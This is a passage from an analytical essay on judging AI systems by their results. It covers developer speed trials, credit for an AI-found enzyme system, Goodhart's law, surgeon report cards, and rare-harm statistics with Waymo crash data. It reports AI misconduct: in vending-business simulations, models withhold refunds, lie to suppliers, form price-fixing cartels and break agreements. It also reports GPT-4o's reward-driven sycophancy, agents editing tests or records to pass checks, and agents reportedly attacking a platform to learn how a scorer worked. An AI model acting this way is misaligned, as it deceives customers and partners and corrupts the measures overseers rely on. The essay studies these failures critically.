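METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that this time, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

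METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three, so the true saving is 31 of 100 hours, or 31 percent. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the measured saving will be only 7 of 70 hours, or 10 percent. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial.

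Some developers failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.

The earlier trial may have had a milder form of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. This makes the measured slowdown somewhat less certain, though it doesn't explain why developers misjudged the tasks they did submit.

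A developer's refusal to give up AI is weak evidence that it speeds up their work. The developers in the first trial thought AI was helping, but they were slower with it. People may also like AI because it makes work less tiring, which is a real benefit but separate from speed.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks chosen by the researchers, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Better recruitment also can't stop programmers from getting out of practice at working alone. If they do, their unaided performance will fall, and the AI's measured uplift will rise even if the AI has not improved.

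### Code after release

Time to finish a task is only an early indicator, since users care whether the software keeps working. In the 2025 trial, developers submitted code of similar quality with and without AI, and spent about the same time on changes that reviewers requested. But these projects have strict standards, and the developers had already thrown out or rewritten much of the AI's output, so the finding is about the AI, the developer and the reviewer together.

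Becker and colleagues also had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of what a task required but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that checked only whether the main function worked would have counted such attempts as successes, although the projects would not have accepted them without changes.

After release, a company can count defects, reversions (changes that engineers later undo) and outages without asking anyone to grade the code. It is harder to work out how many of them AI caused. METR mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4 percent of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. An author label records which tool wrote a change, but not who chose a bad design or whether a tired reviewer approved the change without reading it.

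Suppose a firm adopts AI agents, and its releases rise from 100 to 200 a month while failed releases rise from 5 to 8. The firm has 60 percent more failures, but its failure rate has fallen from 5 to 4 percent. The rate might have fallen because AI writes safer code, or because the extra releases are mostly small, easy changes. If the rate had risen instead, it might have been because reviewers had twice as much to read.

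A stronger test would assign tasks at random, as METR did, and then track the released code for a year. It would have to be much larger than METR's trials, because outages are rare and comparing their rates takes thousands of cases. Even then, researchers could not tell how many outages to blame on the model, because the measured effect of allowing AI would include any change in how carefully people checked the code.

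### Who discovered the enzymes

Credit for scientific discoveries is even harder to divide, because they also depend on earlier work by people outside the team. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a long series of repeated DNA sequences, similar in layout to CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction".

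Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's team asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

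*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites the agents' session transcripts as evidence that Claude spotted the repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the search, but people chose the enzyme family and database beforehand and had more influence afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the technical report describes a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists also did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

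Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that people and prior knowledge guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

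Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that Claude was not trained on users' conversations, and that the company's biology team could not see those conversations. If so, the Copenhagen team's unpublished work did not reach Claude through the team's chats with it. Claude could still have drawn on published research, as any biologist would. The enzyme was already known, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers knew about these systems.

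The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's headline. Claude probably noticed the repeats without anyone pointing to them, but in a search that experts had set up well. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted by Recul, said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and noted that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Anthropic could test how much the experts mattered by repeating the search several times, with some briefs written by its biologists and others by people with no training in biology. If the agents found the repeats equally often with both kinds of brief, the biologists' choice of brief would have contributed little to the result.

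That experiment would not show how much the discovery added to science. If Mestre's account is right, people already knew about the repeats and would probably have published them eventually, so Claude's contribution was to make them public sooner. It is also unclear how much it helps to have them sooner, because nobody yet knows what the system does.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to develop new ones, and some forecasts of AI progress depend on how much this speeds them up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one such forecast in mid-2026. Its model starts from how much faster people currently code with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that they work twice as fast.

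Kokotajlo reached that figure by weighing estimates that varied widely. In METR's second trial, time savings of 4 and 18 percent implied an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because of the withheld tasks. The highest figure was 4, the geometric mean of the answers to an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026. (A few very large answers raise a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher.

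A value of 2 is a reasonable compromise, but nobody measured it. In METR's first trial, developers believed they were about 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually about 0.84 times as fast, which is a good reason to distrust surveys. Staff at an AI company may judge better, and they had much stronger models, but they also have more reason to believe in the product. Respondents may also count work that nobody would have done without AI. Someone who makes ten charts in the time two used to take is five times as fast at making charts, but may learn little from the extra eight.

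The forecast is sensitive to this starting value. The model assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so an uplift of 2 becomes 3 after one doubling and 5 after the next. If the doubling time is six months, uplift takes about 19 months to reach 10 from a starting value of 2, 33 months from 1.2, and less than 10 months from 4.

A gain in coding speed also produces a smaller gain in research speed. If coding takes up half of a project and AI doubles its speed, the project finishes only 1.33 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the pace, unless AI also sped up the other half, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them. To estimate AI's effect on a whole laboratory, researchers would need to know how fast the laboratory would have advanced without AI. A company is unlikely to give up its best tools for a year to find out, and comparing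 a laboratory with its own past would mix the effect of AI with that of new staff and more computing power.

### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers think evaluators should measure the performance of the human-AI team as a whole. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that testing AI alone pushes developers towards systems that replace people. Developers improve whatever the tests reward, and an AI tested alone gets no credit for asking a useful question or explaining its answer so that someone can check it. A more accurate system can even make a team perform worse if people find its mistakes harder to predict.

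One proposal is to start with software. Participants would work on real tasks from open-source projects in one of four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person working alongside AI, or a person and AI taking turns. Evaluators would record the quality of the code, the time it took, and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test people without AI before and after the tasks, to see whether working with it had improved or weakened their skills.

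One objection to team tests is their cost. A company can run an automated benchmark overnight, but it has to recruit and pay people for a team test. Kulveit and colleagues would reserve full team tests for systems close to release. Another objection is that people differ in how well they work with AI, so a team's score depends partly on who was in it. Randomly assigning people and measuring this skill would help, though both require more participants.

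A more serious objection is that a team's results can hide what the system could do unaided. Suppose a person must approve every program and can check only 60 a month. An AI that can write 60 good programs a month and one that can write 600 would produce the same team result. An evaluator who saw only that result would miss a tenfold difference in ability, which would matter if the company later dropped the approval step or someone stole the model. Team results can also hide a system's weaknesses. A hospital may get excellent results with an AI system that would be dangerous on its own, because doctors catch most of its errors.

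Kulveit and colleagues accept that solo tests are still necessary, and their proposed experiment includes AI working alone. Solo tests are easy to arrange for software because evaluators can run the AI's code on a separate computer where failures hurt nobody. In medicine, a solo test would mean letting the system treat patients with no doctor able to overrule it. Evaluators can instead record the system's decision before the doctor sees the case, but if the doctor rejects that decision, there will be no outcome to check it against.

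## When the result becomes the target

Once evaluators can measure a system's results, its developers will try to improve them by keeping the versions with the best results and training new ones to do better. The fifth condition is that the measure continues to reflect the goal while they do this. Goodhart's law is the tendency for this condition to fail. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start to rely on it "for control purposes". A more common wording today is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

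### Four ways to lose the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best scores also means choosing the luckiest | The hospital with this year's highest survival rate was partly lucky, and its rate will probably fall next year |
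| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it | Shorter hospital stays often go with faster recovery, until a system starts sending people home while they are still ill |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | Satisfied customers complain less, but hiding the complaints form does not satisfy anyone |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for each dead cobra, so people bred cobras |

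The regressional kind is unavoidable whenever a measure is imperfect, but it is also the easiest to correct. Suppose a system's score is its true value plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Then:

expected true value above average = score above average × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a system chosen for scoring 4 points above average has an expected true value 2 points above average. It is still a good choice, because a higher score means a higher expected true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule to discount the score in advance.

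The discount works much less well when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so the systems that score highest in that group tend to be worse.

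A simpler case gives a similar result. Suppose true values and ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of 1, but one measurement in 100 has an error with a standard deviation of 10.

| Score above average | Expected true value, normal errors only | Expected true value, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

With the rare errors included, a buyer who chose the system that scored 8 would probably get an ordinary one, and would have done much better with the one that scored 4. In practice, the large errors might come from a bug in the scoring or a loophole that only one system found. This makes superhuman systems harder to judge, because people would expect astonishing scores from them. The calculation also assumes that errors are unrelated to true values, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops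 this assumption.

### Surgeons with report cards

Death is about as clear an outcome as medicine has, but publishing death rates still went wrong. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing its own report cards in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

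*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared these states with the rest of the country, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. The policy worked by the published measure, as deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier studies had credited a similar fall to better care.

However, bypass patients had also become 3.7 to 5.3 percent less ill relative to those in other states, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before surgery. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals cannot easily turn away, did not become less ill. In a separate survey, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

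The harm fell on people who were already sick. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Second heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 percent. Deaths in this group rose clearly in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

A surgeon's record can improve while more people die. Suppose that 10 percent of very ill patients die with surgery and 20 percent die without it. A surgeon who turns away ten of them can expect one fewer death on the report card, but two of the ten will die instead of one.

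Surgeons can still be tempted to avoid sick patients after their results are adjusted for illness, because they can see things about a patient that the database doesn't record. Dranove and colleagues note that weaker surgeons have another reason to avoid the sick. Healthy patients do almost as well with any surgeon, so treating mostly healthy patients hides a lack of skill.

The study covers at most the first four years, and the long-run effects may have been better. Sicker patients also became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which was one aim of publication. Even so, the precedent is discouraging, because an AI system that can pass difficult cases to a human could protect its record in the same way. A system that predicts deaths better than any surgeon would also be better at choosing which cases to pass on.

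### Models running a shop

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests language models by having them run a vending machine business. In its simulation, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and spends a simulated year choosing stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The model is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the average final balance across five runs, which has no upper limit.

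Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the Vending-Bench record at $5,478 until February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus told a customer it had paid a refund when it had not, and misled suppliers about its purchases. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 Vending-Bench* reports that it told one supplier it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent price cut. In its end-of-year review, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. In a competitive version of the test, it organised its three rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

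The unpaid refunds can explain only part of a lead of about $2,500, and later results are mixed on whether misconduct raises earnings. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception, although the model still joined some cartels. Honesty seems to have lowered its earnings, but a post collected by Backlist gives weakness against adversarial agents as another cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the competitive version without deceiving anyone, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*.

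The misconduct returned in June with Claude Fable 5. It falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

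Claude Opus 5 then set a record in the competitive version, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and took a week to say so, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings may be right, since Anthropic's audit did not test the model in this market.

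GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Real shops have produced less profit and more confusion. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office, and Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes the experiment as a failure full of hallucinations. Futurism reports that an AI running a newsroom kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and ruined the business. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000, but a shop can increase sales by selling at a loss, so this figure doesn't show whether the machines made a profit.

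Even profit can be hard to interpret over a short period. Mona, an agent that runs a real shop for Andon Labs, lost money on one event in return for publicity. The loss appears in the accounts immediately, while any benefit may come months later and look like ordinary sales.

A real business that cheated its customers would eventually lose some of them, and price-fixing can bring fines. The simulated year ends before much of that could happen. Longer tests that counted more of these losses would narrow the gap between profit and good conduct, but only for misconduct that somebody discovers. The models were also told to pursue a number, so the simulation is weak evidence of how they would run a shop under ordinary instructions. It is still good evidence that someone who ranked models by final balance alone would have put Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 first without learning how they made their money.

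### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal,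 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good before the launch. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched the model.

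The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B tests were a poor check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to optimize. If a model learns to get approval by agreeing with users, its ratings will rise in both training and testing. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

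This episode counts in favour of expert judgment. A few people's vague discomfort was a better guide than users' measured preferences, and OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good. But the experts were judging tone and manner, which people can still do competently. A thumbs-up is also closer to a grade than to an outcome, because the user gives it after reading the answer but before acting on it. An outcome would be whether someone who quit a job on ChatGPT's advice was better off a year later, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention measuring anything like that.

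### Altering the reading

Measurement tampering makes the record itself false, unlike the earlier examples, in which users did press the button to approve of GPT-4o's flattery and surgeons did not operate on the patients missing from their lists. A system alters the reading instead of the thing being measured, much as someone could hold a match under a thermostat's thermometer instead of heating the room. Manheim and Garrabrant call the general case metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades. A coding agent could do the same by editing the tests that its program fails, and a shop agent that keeps its own books could enter sales that never happened.

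In 2022, deliberate manipulation of scores by AI models was mostly a prediction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left it out of its experiments because the models were too weak to attempt it, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked.

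The usual remedies for luck and confounding do not prevent tampering. A randomised trial with a million patients can still give the wrong answer if the system can edit the death records. Evaluators need records that the system cannot alter, such as the bank's own statement of a shop's balance, and they need to check some of the other records against an independent source. If a system has falsified 20 of 1,000 records, investigating 100 at random gives about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance is much lower if the system can guess which records people will check.

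### Getting what we measure

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes a slower and broader form of the problem. Goals that people can measure are easier to pursue than goals they can't, and Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it needs a score to learn from. A police force's AI system could learn to reduce reported crime much more readily than it could learn to make people safe. More powerful systems would keep improving such figures long after the improvements stopped reflecting what people want. Society could lose its ability to notice problems and change course while the statistics all looked fine.

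One objection is that institutions have always relied on crude measures and have usually coped by correcting them. The surgeon report cards partly support this, because researchers did discover the damage. But they could only do so because the government's insurance records also covered heart attack patients who never had surgery. Nobody could correct a measure in this way if the only data came from the system that was trying to score well on it.

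Stuhlmüller and Byun, then at the research organisation Ought, argue in *The spectrum* (2022) that developers should avoid this problem by supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

A process-based AI system would divide a long task into short steps that people understand, and developers would train each step on human examples or feedback. For example, to assess whether iron supplements would help a particular person, the system would clarify what the person hopes to gain, search for studies, keep those that were well designed and involved similar people, and combine their findings. A person can check the purpose of each step without knowing the final answer.

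The proposal could work for questions whose outcomes take decades, and it leaves no final score for the system to game. A newer version of the idea is called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", according to *Thoughts on process based supervision*. The system earns its reward when a supervisor approves a step, whatever happens later, so it gains nothing from a step secretly meant to raise a later score.

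But somebody has to approve the steps, and if the system is superhuman, this returns the job of judging it to experts who cannot follow it. A supervisor who approved only moves that looked sensible would probably have stopped AlphaGo from playing move 37. Christiano gives the example of an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with a physics argument that nobody understands. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it and give up whatever such designs might achieve.

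Dividing the work into smaller steps helps when each step is easy to check, as in a computer-checked proof. It helps less with a judgment that cannot be divided into steps, such as a Go player's sense of a position. A system trained on approval can also learn to please the people judging it, as GPT-4o did with its users. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on the final score usually produces a better score. In image recognition and language, systems trained this way replaced ones built from understandable parts, and companies that compete on performance will face the same pressure in other fields.

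They also describe a compromise for an AI business adviser. The system would suggest only actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and a separate model would choose among equally good-looking ones by predicting their long-term results. This would prevent many disasters but also exclude any excellent idea that looked bad to the supervisor.

It is probably better to judge skill by results and conduct by process. People can recognize an invented quote in an email to a supplier without being better shopkeepers than Claude, so they can enforce a rule against lying to suppliers even when they don't understand the business strategy. This works for plain lies but less well for conduct that has a respectable excuse, such as the behavior Andon Labs described in its post on Fable 5, subtitled "Misbehaving, with Plausible Deniability".

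### Protecting a measure

Evaluators who keep using outcomes can make them harder to exploit by hiding the metric. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes that report cards changed which patients surgeons accepted, and improved quality, only when the public could see them. Secrecy therefore removed the incentive to improve as well, but that matters less for AI, where an evaluator may want only to measure a system and can leave its improvement to other methods. However, a capable system can often guess what evaluators are likely to count, such as the bank balance of a shop it runs.

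*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) favours using several metrics at once. If their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the discount for luck. In the earlier example, a system that scored 4 points above average on one measure had an expected true value of 2. If it averaged 4 on two such measures, the expected value would be 2.7, and on four, 3.2. Averaging can't correct for something that all the measures miss, and OpenAI's fixed tests and A/B tests both missed sycophancy. A system can also exploit a combined score by doing very well on the easy parts, unless some of the measures are pass-or-fail limits. For example, an evaluator could disqualify any shop agent that withheld refunds it owed, however much money it made.

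Changing whom the measure covers often helps more. A surgeon can lower the death rate among patients who have surgery by refusing to operate on the sickest, but those patients still count in the death rate among everyone referred for surgery. Evaluators could likewise count every case that reaches an AI system, including those it hands to someone else.

Developers could also keep some outcomes out of training. For example, they could train a chatbot on users' ratings and ask a random sample of users months later how its advice turned out. Because the chatbot isn't trained on those answers, a rise in ratings without a rise in later satisfaction would be a warning.

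A measure of real-world results becomes less reliable if developers also use it to choose between versions of a system. Suppose they measure ten versions, whose true values and measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and keep the one with the highest score. On average, the winner will score about 2.2 above the mean, but its true value will be only about 1.1 above it. Measuring the winner again on new results would reveal the gap, because its second score would average about 1.1 above the mean. A second measurement would not reveal a version that scored well because of a flaw in the measure itself, since the same flaw would raise its score again. To detect that, evaluators would need a different kind of outcome that developers had not used to train or select the system.

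## Rare harms: what a clean record shows

The sixth condition for judging a system by results first requires bad results to be common enough to count. Many of the harms people worry about most are too rare for that. A driverless car might run for decades without killing anyone, even if it is more dangerous than a human driver.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

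(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

According to the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a medical AI has handled 1,000 cases without a fatal error, its true rate of fatal errors could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. It may also be far lower, or even zero, because the record only rules out higher rates. Lowering that upper limit tenfold takes ten times as many clean cases.

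### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a rate no worse than that, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

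| What the test must show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20 percent below the human one, with some failures | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Cars that really are 20 percent safer than human drivers have an 80 percent chance of passing the test in the second row. Even much safer cars could fail the test in the first row, which requires 275 million miles without a death. The chance of passing it is 5 percent for cars exactly as safe as human drivers, 22 percent for cars twice as safe, and 74 percent for cars ten times as safe.

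*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not depend on that distribution, and the approximation is good enough for the 11 billion figure because testers would expect about 100 deaths over that distance. The approximation fails for much safer cars. If cars had 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, RAND's formula would require 177 million miles, which must be too low, since even a test with no deaths requires 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

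### Waymo's record

Waymo, a robotaxi company, has the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

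| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

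Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, against an expected 93. Their advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, where they had 88 against an expected 169. Those 88 were about half of all their injury crashes.

These figures use the methods of a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, from Waymo's own research programme. The paper covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo later put the reduction in serious crashes at 92 percent, after about 170 million miles. The reduction in crashes with any injury has hardly changed, from 80 percent after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), to 82 percent now. If the early result had been mostly luck, the reduction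 would probably have shrunk over the next 264 million miles.

### The human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded areas have more crashes. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total.

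Human drivers do not report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of crashes with any injury go unreported to police, and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the expected number of these crashes for human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The reduction would therefore still be large even if the correction were entirely wrong. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

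The benchmark cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for measuring Waymo's effect on road safety today, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

### Outside checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68 percent overall but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 percent higher than for humans, though the sample was small.

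Even counting crashes took some judgment. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the IIHS researchers reviewed 736 driverless and supervised crashes and kept the 22 percent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported.

IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates. IIHS's result for Waymo also depends on the company's own mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage figures because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its results are consistent with a large reduction in crashes at intersections.

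*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than among drivers of new cars with modern safety features. Newer cars and their safety features therefore explain little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

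One objection is that Waymo's cars are often empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer because crashes that open an airbag have fallen as much as crashes that injure someone.

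Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark comes from the same areas, so this doesn't undermine the comparison there. But the results may not hold in a snowy town or on a country road.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not quite be enough to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

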